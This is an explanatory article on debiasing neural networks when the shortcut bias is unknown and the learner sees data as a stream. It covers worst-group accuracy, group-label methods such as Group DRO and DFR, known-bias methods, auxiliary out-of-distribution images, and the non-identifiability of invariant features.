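# Debiasing neural networks when the bias is unknown and no out-of-distribution data is available

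## What is an unknown bias, and what does a learner on a data stream lack?

Debiasing a neural network means training it, or correcting it after training, so that its predictions depend on features that stay reliable outside the training data. A classifier, here a network that sorts images into classes, learns from examples labeled with the correct class, and it may use anything in those examples that predicts the label. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

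Grass is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model must work. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, defines the class and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. The shortcut's association with the label in the training data is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on the shortcut is biased.

In a well-known case from medical imaging, networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on pictures that lacked an object but kept its usual surroundings. The unmodified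 model reported the missing object in 56 to 65% of cases.

Researchers use these terms loosely and disagree about which cases they cover. Ye and colleagues give each training example a class label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, and define a spurious correlation as an association between the two in which the same attribute also appears with other classes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that this excludes perfect correlations. If every cow in the training set stood on grass and no other animal did, the correlation would still be spurious. This matters in practice because many methods that work without bias labels look for training examples that break the pattern, and a perfect correlation leaves none.

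### A background that matches 95% of the time

Suppose that a training set has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of each class. It then contains 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the shortcut (here, the background) classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong. In this dataset, 950 images are bias-aligned and 50 are bias-conflicting. A group is all the examples that share one class and one value of the shortcut feature, so the dataset has four groups. A group label (or bias label) records which group an example is in.

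Suppose one classifier uses only the background and predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. A second classifier uses only the animal and is correct 90% of the time on any background.

| Group | Images in a set like the training data | Images in a balanced test set | Background-only classifier | Animal-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 250 | 0% | 90% |
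| Camel on sand | 475 | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 250 | 0% | 90% |

On new data with the same proportions as the training set, the background-only classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, or 95%. On a test set with 250 images from each group, it gets 500 right, or 50%, the same as guessing at random. Its worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%.

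Average accuracy hides this because it weights each group by its size: 0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% + 0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% = 95%. The two failing groups make up 5% of the data, so total failure on them lowers the average by five points. Ranking the two classifiers by average accuracy on such data would favor the one that does not use the animal.

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of group *g* in the training data and *L*<sub>g</sub> is the model's average loss on that group, ERM minimises Σ *p*<sub>g</sub>*L*<sub>g</sub>, which weights each group by its share. The worst-group loss is max *L*<sub>g</sub>. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive it by supposing that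 the groups could appear in any proportions at test time. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the highest average loss the model can have on any mix of the groups is its loss on the worst group. Similarly, its accuracy on any mix is at least its worst-group accuracy.

Networks tend to learn easy features before hard ones, so a shortcut that is simpler than the core feature has a head start.

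Waterbirds, the most familiar benchmark, has almost the same proportions as the cows and camels. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, and 60.0% on its worst group. The network had evidently learned something about the birds, since a rule that used only the background would have scored zero on that group.

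*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that a model relies on a shortcut. The gap doesn't prove this, since a group can also score badly because it has few images or hard ones. The paper distinguishes worst-group accuracy from accuracy on the smallest group because the worst group depends on the model and the smallest only on the data, though they are usually the same group. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* measured 59.8% accuracy overall and 47.5% on the worst of four object-and-background groups for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model that takes both images and text.

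### Labelled, suspected and unknown

The options for dealing with a bias depend on what the people training the model know about it. Nam and colleagues distinguish three cases.

The bias may be labelled, meaning that someone has recorded the shortcut's value for every training example, such as "grass" or "sand" next to "cow" or "camel". Much of the field assumes this. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need group labels. Someone must also decide what to record. A watermark is either present or absent, but a background colour has no natural "yes" value, so the study assigns one arbitrarily. It also considers only one shortcut at a time, though several can operate at once.

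People may instead know only the type of bias. For example, nobody has annotated the images, but experts have established that networks trained on a certain dataset rely more on texture than on shape. They can then design training data or a training method to reduce the reliance on texture. Nam and colleagues point out that identifying the type of bias also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to run careful experiments.

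In the remaining state, nobody knows anything about the shortcut. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) defines unknown biases as those that humans did not think of beforehand, and which therefore cannot be labelled in advance. One bias its method found was the visible area of hair, in a network that classified faces by gender. It is easy to see why hair would matter once someone has named it, but a dataset's makers would have had to think of hair area before they could annotate it.

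Tests can also show that a network relies on a shortcut without identifying the shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, then blacked out parts of the test images. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, performance on some conditions fell to about the level of guessing. Shortcuts do not explain all of this, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lung outline, fluid around the lungs can show beyond it, and the cut edges may disturb the network. But the pattern also held for pneumonia, and the researchers took the results together as evidence of spurious correlation in the dataset. Their test did not require knowing the shortcut, but it did require outlines of the lungs,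 and so knowledge of where the core features are. A learner facing an unknown bias may lack that knowledge too.

### Offline, continual and streaming learning

All the training described so far is offline learning, in which the learner has the whole dataset and can pass over it as often as needed. The Waterbirds network that scored 60.0% on its worst group was trained for 300 passes.

In continual learning, the data come as a sequence of tasks, each with its own classes or conditions, and the data from earlier tasks are mostly unavailable by the time later ones arrive. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with handwritten digits. The network first learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and at every stage it should recognise all the digits seen so far. It can make several passes over the current pair. If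 it only trains on each pair in turn, its accuracy on earlier digits drops almost to zero, because it always predicts a digit from the most recent pair.

That loss is called forgetting. Let *a*<sub>i,j</sub> be the accuracy on task *i* after the model has trained on task *j*. The forgetting of task *i* after training on task *j* is *a*<sub>i,i</sub> − *a*<sub>i,j</sub>, so if accuracy falls from 90% just after the model learns a task to 60% later, forgetting is 30 points. The usual remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of past examples that the learner mixes into later training. *Online Continual Learning* (Bidaki, Mohammadkhah et al., 2025) reviewed 81 approaches and found that 62 used some form of replay.

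Streaming learning is continual learning in which the learner sees each example only once unless it stores the example. Most papers call this online continual learning. Cossu and colleagues reserve "streaming machine learning" for a neighbouring field whose methods also work in one pass but only adapt to current data, without trying to retain earlier knowledge. Bidaki and colleagues require a single pass, while Cossu and colleagues allow a few updates on the same small batch before discarding it. Some studies also let classes recur across tasks, while others require new classes in each task.

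In *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026), the learner receives a small batch *A*<sub>t</sub> from the stream at each step and draws a second batch *B*<sub>t</sub> from a memory that holds at most *m* past examples. It then updates its weights once to reduce the sum of the losses on the two batches. It gets no signal when one task ends and another begins. *DuoCL* (2026) adds the constraint that batches arrive at a fixed rate whether or not training on the previous one has finished, so a method too slow for the stream has to skip some of them.

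### What the streaming learner goes without

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced DropTop, a debiasing method for data streams, in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*. They noted that a learner on a stream lacks prior knowledge of the bias and auxiliary data. It also lacks other resources that offline debiasing can use: repeated passes over the data, the full dataset, knowledge of future classes, memory for extra data, and a validation set with group labels.

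Repeated passes over the training data can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass. Average accuracy was 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, compared with 60.0% after 300 passes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% after one pass and 41.1% after fifty. The experiment only approximates a stream, because the images did not arrive task by task, but after one pass the Waterbirds network was close to the background-only classifier in the worked example.

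Without the full dataset, the learner also has trouble noticing exceptions to the bias. Suppose the 1,000 cows and camels arrive in random order, ten at a time. The chance that a batch contains no bias-conflicting image is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so in most batches the background predicts the animal perfectly. Only a count kept over many batches could show that it doesn't always do so, and keeping that count requires knowing that background is the attribute to track.

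Future classes can change which features are shortcuts. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from birds by the dog's legs. This works until another four-legged animal appears. The network then misclassifies the new animal and has to unlearn what it learned. An offline learner trained on all the classes at once would have had a reason to look for a better feature from the start. A shortcut learned on one task can also affect predictions on later or earlier tasks, which *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) calls forward and backward bias transfer.

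A learner on a data stream also has limited memory. Some offline methods use auxiliary out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which are examples from outside the task's distribution that show during training which features to suppress. On a stream, these examples would take up memory needed for the replay buffer, which is already small. The main experiments in *What Must Replay Preserve?* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a buffer of 500 images for 100 classes, or five per class. If a dataset like that were 95% bias-aligned, a random buffer of that size would hold about one bias-conflicting image for every four classes.

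Finally, a streaming learner has no validation set, the data researchers hold back to choose settings such as how long to train, for tasks it has not met. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and found that successful methods rely on group labels at this stage, even where they need none for training. When the bias is unknown, nobody could write those labels. Choosing settings is easier on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set. They could do this only because they had made the images themselves, and they warned that tuning on a skewed set would be harder and noisier. At the training set's proportions, the 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land.

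### Other things called bias

Class imbalance is a different problem, though the two often occur together. Yang and colleagues separate them by splitting an image *x* into core features *x*<sub>core</sub> and other attributes *a*, and rewriting the probability of a class with Bayes' theorem:

P(*y* | *x*) = [P(*x*<sub>core</sub> | *y*) / P(*x*<sub>core</sub>)] × [P(*a* | *y*, *x*<sub>core</sub>) / P(*a* | *x*<sub>core</sub>)] × P(*y*)

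The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should hold everywhere. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, but only where the core features leave some doubt about the class. Class imbalance distorts P(*y*), the frequency of the class. The cow and camel dataset has a strong shortcut but no class imbalance, since P(*y*) is one half for each class. A set of 900 cows and 100 camels on random backgrounds would have class imbalance but no shortcut. Waterbirds has both, since landbirds on land make up 73% of its training images, so its worst-group figures do not measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

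Continual learning has its own bias, which favors the most recently learned classes and can be very large. On a stream of 100 tasks, *STABLE* (2026) compares the usual trainable final layer with one that assigns an image to the class whose average it most resembles. The method L2P scored 34.43% with the trainable layer and 68.60% with the other, a gap that fits the known bias of trainable layers toward recent classes.

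A simple correction removes much of this preference. When Deng and colleagues deleted the part of a replay method that holds the scores of newer classes steady on old images, accuracy fell by 14.9 points. Adding a single constant, fitted separately for each model, to the scores of the latest task's classes reduced the drop to 1.8 points. This correction would not help the background-only classifier. If cows and camels belong to the same task, the constant shifts both scores equally and doesn't change the choice between them. A constant for cows alone would either be too small to change any answer or make the classifier call every animal a cow, and in both cases worst-group accuracy would stay at 0%.

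Fairness overlaps with shortcut bias when the shortcut is a protected attribute such as gender or skin tone. In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA task, a model must tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group. Li and colleagues look for unknown biases using a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to recognise members of a class equally often whatever their value of the attribute. Yang and colleagues add that when the attribute alone defines the groups, as with a demographic category, maximising worst-group performance is the same goal as minimax fairness. The overlap is only partial, because a model can perform badly on a demographic group without using a shortcut, simply because it saw too few examples of that group. A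 shortcut can also cause errors that are unfair to no one, such as failing to recognise cows on sand.

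## What do offline debiasing methods need to be told?

When a shortcut predicts the label almost as well as a core feature, the training data alone do little to make a network rely on the core feature instead. Offline debiasing methods therefore use additional information. Some use group labels, some use knowledge of the type of shortcut to expect, and some use extra images that contain the shortcut but none of the classes.

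Kim and colleagues say a streaming learner lacks such help because future tasks are unknown and memory is limited. These constraints are a bigger problem for some of the methods than for others.

### Group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Each training example is a triplet (*x*, *y*, *g*) of image, class and group. If θ stands for the network's weights and *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) for its average loss on group *g*, the objective is

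min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ)

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the rough idea: compute every group's loss, train only on the group with the highest loss, and repeat. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. Theirs gives each group a weight *q*<sub>g</sub>, with the weights summing to one, and alternates between two updates:

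*q*<sub>g</sub> ← *q*<sub>g</sub> exp(η<sub>q</sub>*L*<sub>g</sub>) / Σ<sub>h</sub> *q*<sub>h</sub> exp(η<sub>q</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub>)

θ ← θ − η<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> *q*<sub>g</sub>∇*L*<sub>g</sub>

Here η<sub>q</sub> and η<sub>θ</sub> are step sizes. The original algorithm draws one group at a time. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which adapts the method to reduce gaps between languages in speech recognition, describes a batch version in which *L*<sub>g</sub> is the average loss on the group's examples in the current batch.

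In the cows and camels example, suppose a network that relies on the background has a loss of 0.1 on each bias-aligned group and 2.0 on each bias-conflicting group. All four group weights start at 0.25. One update with η<sub>q</sub> = 0.5, a large step size chosen to make the effect visible, changes the weights to 0.14 for each bias-aligned group and 0.36 for each bias-conflicting group. The bias-conflicting groups now have 72% of the weight, although they contain only 5% of the images.

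Group DRO only works if the network cannot memorise the training set. A large network can drive its loss on every training image close to zero, which leaves no high-loss group to give more weight to. With ordinary settings, Group DRO's accuracy on CelebA's worst group was 41.1%, the same as standard training. A much stronger penalty on large network weights raised it to 86.7%.

Group labels also made up for short training. After a single pass over Waterbirds, standard training reached 6.7% accuracy on the worst group, while Group DRO reached 86.0%. However, Group DRO samples every group equally often, so in as many steps as Waterbirds has images, it would use each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 21 times. A streaming learner could reuse images this way only if it had stored them.

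Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs far fewer group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network in the standard way, without group labels. They then discard its last layer, which turns the earlier layers' features into class scores, and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the second stage is only a logistic regression.

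To see why this can be enough, suppose the earlier layers output *a*, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and *b*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Suppose standard training produces the score *a* + 2*b*, where a positive score means "cow". A cow on sand scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a camel, even though *a* is correct. In a balanced set, *b* has no relation to the class, so giving it weight does not help the new layer classify the images.

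Real networks seem to compute something like *a*. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network may already have had good bird features, because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

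They therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1, in the top half and the core feature in the bottom half. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly, every network scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed photographs of cars and trucks. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, it recovered the core feature in all three cases. So DFR can fail when a shortcut is both perfect and much simpler than the core feature, because the earlier layers may then encode too little of the core feature for a new last layer to use.

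The table gives worst-group accuracies from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is words such as "never". In CivilComments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which demographics the comment mentions.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
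|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Validation set only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

These gains cost some average accuracy. On Waterbirds it fell from 98.1% to 93.5% with Group DRO and 94.2% with DFR.

The figures date from 2022 or earlier, but newer work still has this requirement. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends Group DRO to cases where each group's own distribution is uncertain. For each training example, the algorithm searches for an altered version that the current network handles worse, then uses the losses on these versions to set the group weights. It still needs a group label for every training example. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call methods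 that use group labels the upper bound for debiasing, but consider the labelling impractical. Their own method uses no group labels for debiasing and improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over standard training.

When tasks arrive in a stream, someone would have to identify the shortcut in each new task and label examples while they were still available. Group DRO also needs examples from every group to estimate the losses. Once a task's data are gone, it cannot increase the weights of that task's groups when forgetting raises their losses, unless the replay buffer holds examples from each group. DFR would have to be repeated as new tasks arrive, because the earlier layers keep changing. Repeating it takes little compute but requires a balanced set covering all the tasks so far. Group-balanced replay, as in the method BGS, can maintain such a set, but only with group labels.

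### A known type of bias

Texture is the usual example of a shortcut that people expect but cannot label, because it is hard to list every possible texture and record which one each image has. Collecting images whose textures are unusual for their class is also expensive.

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, proposed a way around this, called ReBias. ReBias trains the main network *f* alongside a deliberately limited network *g* that can use little except the shortcut. When the shortcut is texture, *g* is an image network that sees only small patches at a time, too small to show an object's overall shape. *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproducibility study of ReBias, describes the method as one standard network plus a set of networks with smaller filters. For video, where the shortcut may be a static scene and the core feature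 is movement, *g* can be a network that processes single frames.

ReBias then trains *f* to be as statistically independent of *g* as possible:

min<sub>f</sub> { *L*(*f*) + λ max<sub>g</sub> [HSIC(*f*, *g*) − λ<sub>g</sub>*L*(*g*)] }

*L*(*f*) and *L*(*g*) are the two networks' losses on the task, and λ and λ<sub>g</sub> are positive constants. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two networks' outputs depend on each other. With the right settings, it is zero only when they are independent. The inner step trains *g* to predict the labels and to make HSIC as large as it can. The outer step trains *f* to predict the labels while reducing HSIC.

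If both networks predict the labels well, their outputs can't be fully independent, because both correlate with the labels. The constant λ sets how much accuracy on the training data to trade for making *f* differ from *g*. Ideally, *g* would capture the whole shortcut and none of the core feature. Bahng and colleagues do not expect any real *g* to do this, which is one reason they penalize *f* for depending on what *g* detects instead of forbidding it entirely.

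A small demonstration used a dataset with two input numbers, a shortcut and a core feature. The shortcut matched the label perfectly in training, so there were no bias-conflicting examples to learn from. On test data without that correlation, a standard network scored 55% and ReBias scored 89%. ReBias could do this because *g* received only the shortcut number as input, so the researchers had in effect specified which number the method should not rely on.

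Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses knowledge of the bias to change the data. According to *SRM* (Lee, Kim and Nam, 2019), the dataset consists of ImageNet photographs, each repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Each image keeps its shapes and class label, but its texture no longer predicts the label, so a network has to rely on other features.

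Researchers measure the effect with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classified these images by shape 21.4% of the time, and one trained on the stylised version did so 81.4% of the time. Training on the stylised version lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 60.3%, since texture is often useful there. Training on both sets kept accuracy on ordinary photographs at 74.6% and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.8% to 45.7%, but the network classified by shape only 34.7% of the time.

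Kim and colleagues list a third method with these two, the style-based recalibration module (SRM), and say that it uses a generative model to synthesise debiased examples. That description is wrong. SRM is a small layer inside an image network and generates no images. Such a network turns an image into many channels, each of which records where some pattern appears. For each channel, SRM computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values, combines them with learned weights, and converts the result into a number *s* between 0 and 1:

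*s* = sigmoid(BN(*w*<sub>1</sub>μ + *w*<sub>2</sub>σ))

BN is batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step. The layer multiplies the channel by *s*, so a value near zero switches the channel off for that image. The network learns *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> from the class labels along with its other parameters, without anyone specifying a bias.

SRM isn't specifically a debiasing method either. It raised accuracy from 53.93% to 60.69% when Lee, Kim and Nam trained and tested networks on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is useless, but it also raised accuracy from 45.46% to 50.44% on a texture-recognition task. The layer suppresses or strengthens style according to what lowers the training loss. If grass predicts "cow" in the training data, strengthening grass can lower the loss. SRM needs no outside information, so a streaming learner could use it, but these experiments give little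 reason to think it would remove a shortcut.

ReBias and Stylized-ImageNet belong in this class, but they assume that one type of bias will remain the right one to suppress, and that assumption fails on a stream. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that tells dogs from birds by their legs. Legs are a matter of shape, so repainting the images with new textures would leave that shortcut intact. In a later task that depended on texture, suppressing texture would remove the core feature. In *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of methods for known biases, even offline, which is that they reduce one specific bias while real datasets often contain several.

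The procedures these methods use are less of an obstacle. A learner could repaint each image as it arrived. ReBias would need memory for a second network and time to train it, and its estimate of HSIC would be noisy with very small batches, but neither problem rules it out.

### Auxiliary out-of-distribution images

With auxiliary images, the user doesn't have to specify the shortcut. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels is also given photographs of empty fields and deserts. These contain no animals, so any difference between its scores for "cow" and "camel" must come from something else. Penalising that difference should make the network rely less on grass and sand.

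Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, do this with a method called OAT. It adds a second term to the standard loss:

E<sub>(x,y)</sub>[ℓ(*x*, *y*)] + α E<sub>x̃</sub>[ℓ(*x̃*, *t*<sub>unif</sub>)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one image, *x̃* is an auxiliary image, and *t*<sub>unif</sub> = (1/*c*, …, 1/*c*) is a target that gives each of the *c* classes the same probability. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

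Their theory uses a two-class model with one core feature *z*<sub>1</sub> and one shortcut *z*<sub>2</sub>. The model gives the first class the probability σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>), where σ is a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the network relies mostly on the shortcut, so the probability is roughly σ(*w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>). The average gradients of the auxiliary loss are then:

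- for *w*<sub>1</sub>: E[(σ(*w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>) − ½)*z*<sub>1</sub>] = E[σ(*w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>) − ½] × E[*z*<sub>1</sub>] = 0
- for *w*<sub>2</sub>: E[(σ(*w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>) − ½)*z*<sub>2</sub>], which has the same sign as *w*<sub>2</sub>

The gradient for *w*<sub>1</sub> is zero because the auxiliary images lack the core feature, which means *z*<sub>1</sub> averages zero on them and is unrelated to *z*<sub>2</sub>. Training moves each weight against its gradient, which pushes *w*<sub>2</sub> towards zero whether it is positive or negative and leaves *w*<sub>1</sub> unchanged. This depends on the auxiliary images containing the shortcut and not the core feature. If the shortcut is grass, for example, photographs of city streets would do little to reduce the model's reliance on it.

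Park, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, move the penalty to an earlier point in the network. Their method, TAUFE, replaces OAT's second term with

λ E<sub>x̃</sub>[‖*f*(*x̃*)‖²]

where *f*(*x̃*) is the list of feature values that enters the last layer. The penalty pushes all these values towards zero on auxiliary images. Park and colleagues argue that OAT places auxiliary images on the boundary between classes and can drag useful features there too. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average similarity between the features of different classes was 0.116 with standard training, 0.286 with OAT and 0.095 with TAUFE. TAUFE also works for tasks without class probabilities, such as drawing a box around an object.

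Both methods helped most when there were few training images. With 2,500 training images from CIFAR-10, OAT raised accuracy from 65.44% to 72.49%, but with the full training set it raised accuracy only from 94.46% to 95.20%. In a separate test with 500 training images, Park and colleagues measured accuracies of 38.58% for standard training, 40.73% for OAT and 42.51% for TAUFE.

These 2021 results are for ordinary accuracy, and neither paper measured worst-group accuracy. They show that auxiliary images can improve generalisation, but not how much of the improvement comes from dropping a shortcut like grass. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 100 small training images, photographs of places raised OAT's accuracy from 37.90% to 41.84%, while another image set lowered it to 36.21%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which auxiliary set will help.

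### Can a stream learner afford auxiliary images?

Auxiliary data need not exceed the memory limit. Storing as many images as the 5 million that Lee and colleagues selected for OAT would exceed it, but when Park and colleagues trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, TAUFE gained almost four points with only 500 auxiliary images. At CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels, 500 colour images take up about 1.5 megabytes uncompressed. At 224 by 224 pixels they take up about 75 megabytes, and TAUFE gained about five points at that size with 500 photographs of places.

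Needing auxiliary images is a significant but manageable burden for a streaming learner. With a replay buffer of 500 images for 100 classes, storing 500 auxiliary images would double the memory. If total memory were fixed, giving half of it to auxiliary images would cut the buffer from five past images per class to two or three, and forgetting would probably get worse. Auxiliary images need no labels, so a learner with access to a second stream could instead use images from it and discard them.

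Time may be the tighter limit. TAUFE processes one auxiliary image for every training image, which roughly doubles the work per batch, so the learner might have to skip data on a fast stream. Park and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data, so their results don't show whether the penalty works in a single pass.

Auxiliary images must not contain the classes the network has to recognise. Lee and colleagues selected theirs with a classifier trained to separate them from CIFAR-10's classes, and Park and colleagues removed ImageNet's bird and vehicle classes when they used it alongside datasets of birds and cars. On a stream, nobody can filter out classes that have not been announced, and more memory would not solve this problem. If the auxiliary set contains horses and a later task includes horses, TAUFE will have pushed the features of horses towards zero during the earlier tasks.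 Photographs of empty scenes would reduce this risk, but choosing them assumes that the classes will be objects and the shortcuts will be backgrounds, which is prior knowledge about the bias.

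## Can an unknown bias be identified from the training data alone?

Without group labels, knowledge of the type of bias or auxiliary images, a learner has only the training inputs and their labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that a learner can't identify which features are shortcuts from these alone, however many examples it has, because the same data could have come from a process in which a shortcut and a core feature swap roles.

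### Environments and invariant features

An environment is a set of conditions under which data is collected, such as one hospital, region or year. Grass might predict cows well in one region and poorly in another. A feature is invariant if it predicts the label the same way in every environment. Lin and colleagues count only the label's direct causes as invariant, because the probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same whatever else changes. The direct causes are the core features here, and the features whose relation to the label varies are the shortcuts.

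If each training example comes with a record of its environment, a learner can search for features whose relation to the label holds steady. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method of that name (IRM). It divides the network into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier *w* that turns them into a prediction. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in all environments at once:

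*w* ∈ arg min<sub>w̄</sub> *R*<sup>e</sup>(*w̄* ∘ Φ) for every environment *e*

where *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss in environment *e*. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the loss that grows when a small change to the classifier would improve it in some environment.

### Two processes, one dataset

Lin and colleagues' example has a two-class label and two binary features, here called shape and colour. The data come equally from two environments.

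Suppose shape is the core feature. It matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. Now suppose colour is the core feature. It matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. In both cases, whether one feature matches the label is independent of whether the other does, given the label, so the top left entry in the table is 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%.

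| Which features match the label | Shape is core: env. 1 | Shape is core: env. 2 | Shape is core: mixed | Colour is core: env. 1 | Colour is core: env. 2 | Colour is core: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 67.5% | **63.75%** | 68% | 59.5% | **63.75%** |
| Shape only | 15% | 7.5% | **11.25%** | 12% | 10.5% | **11.25%** |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | **21.25%** | 17% | 25.5% | **21.25%** |
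| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | **3.75%** | 3% | 4.5% | **3.75%** |

The mixed columns are identical, so a learner trained only on the mixture cannot distinguish the two cases. If each example's environment were recorded, the learner could pick the feature whose match rate doesn't change between environments.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the example. Let *X*<sub>c</sub> be the core features and *X*<sub>s</sub> the shortcuts behind a distribution P(*X*, *Y*) of inputs and labels mixed from several environments. Then there are alternative sets *X*′<sub>c</sub> and *X*′<sub>s</sub> such that

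- *X*′<sub>c</sub> ≠ *X*<sub>c</sub> and *X*′<sub>c</sub> ∩ *X*<sub>s</sub> ≠ ∅, so the new core set contains at least one former shortcut;
- *X*′<sub>c</sub> and *X*′<sub>s</sub>, with some random noise, generate the same P(*X*, *Y*).

The proof relies on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in any order:

P(*X*<sub>c</sub>, *X*<sub>s</sub>, *Y*) = P(*X*<sub>s</sub>) P(*Y* | *X*<sub>s</sub>) P(*X*<sub>c</sub> | *Y*, *X*<sub>s</sub>)

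The right-hand side describes a way to generate data in which the shortcut is drawn first, then the label from the shortcut, and then the old core feature from both. This produces exactly the original distribution, but now the shortcut causes the label. The roles swap completely when there is only one core feature; when there are several, one of them stops being core in the proof and the shortcuts become core.

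### What happens when methods guess

Some methods try to reconstruct the environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced one such method, EIIL. It trains a reference network in the standard way, freezes it, and divides the examples into two environments to maximize the IRM penalty. If the reference network uses only the shortcut, the division with the largest penalty separates the bias-aligned examples from the bias-conflicting ones. A new network then trains on these environments with IRM or Group DRO. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with the true group labels.

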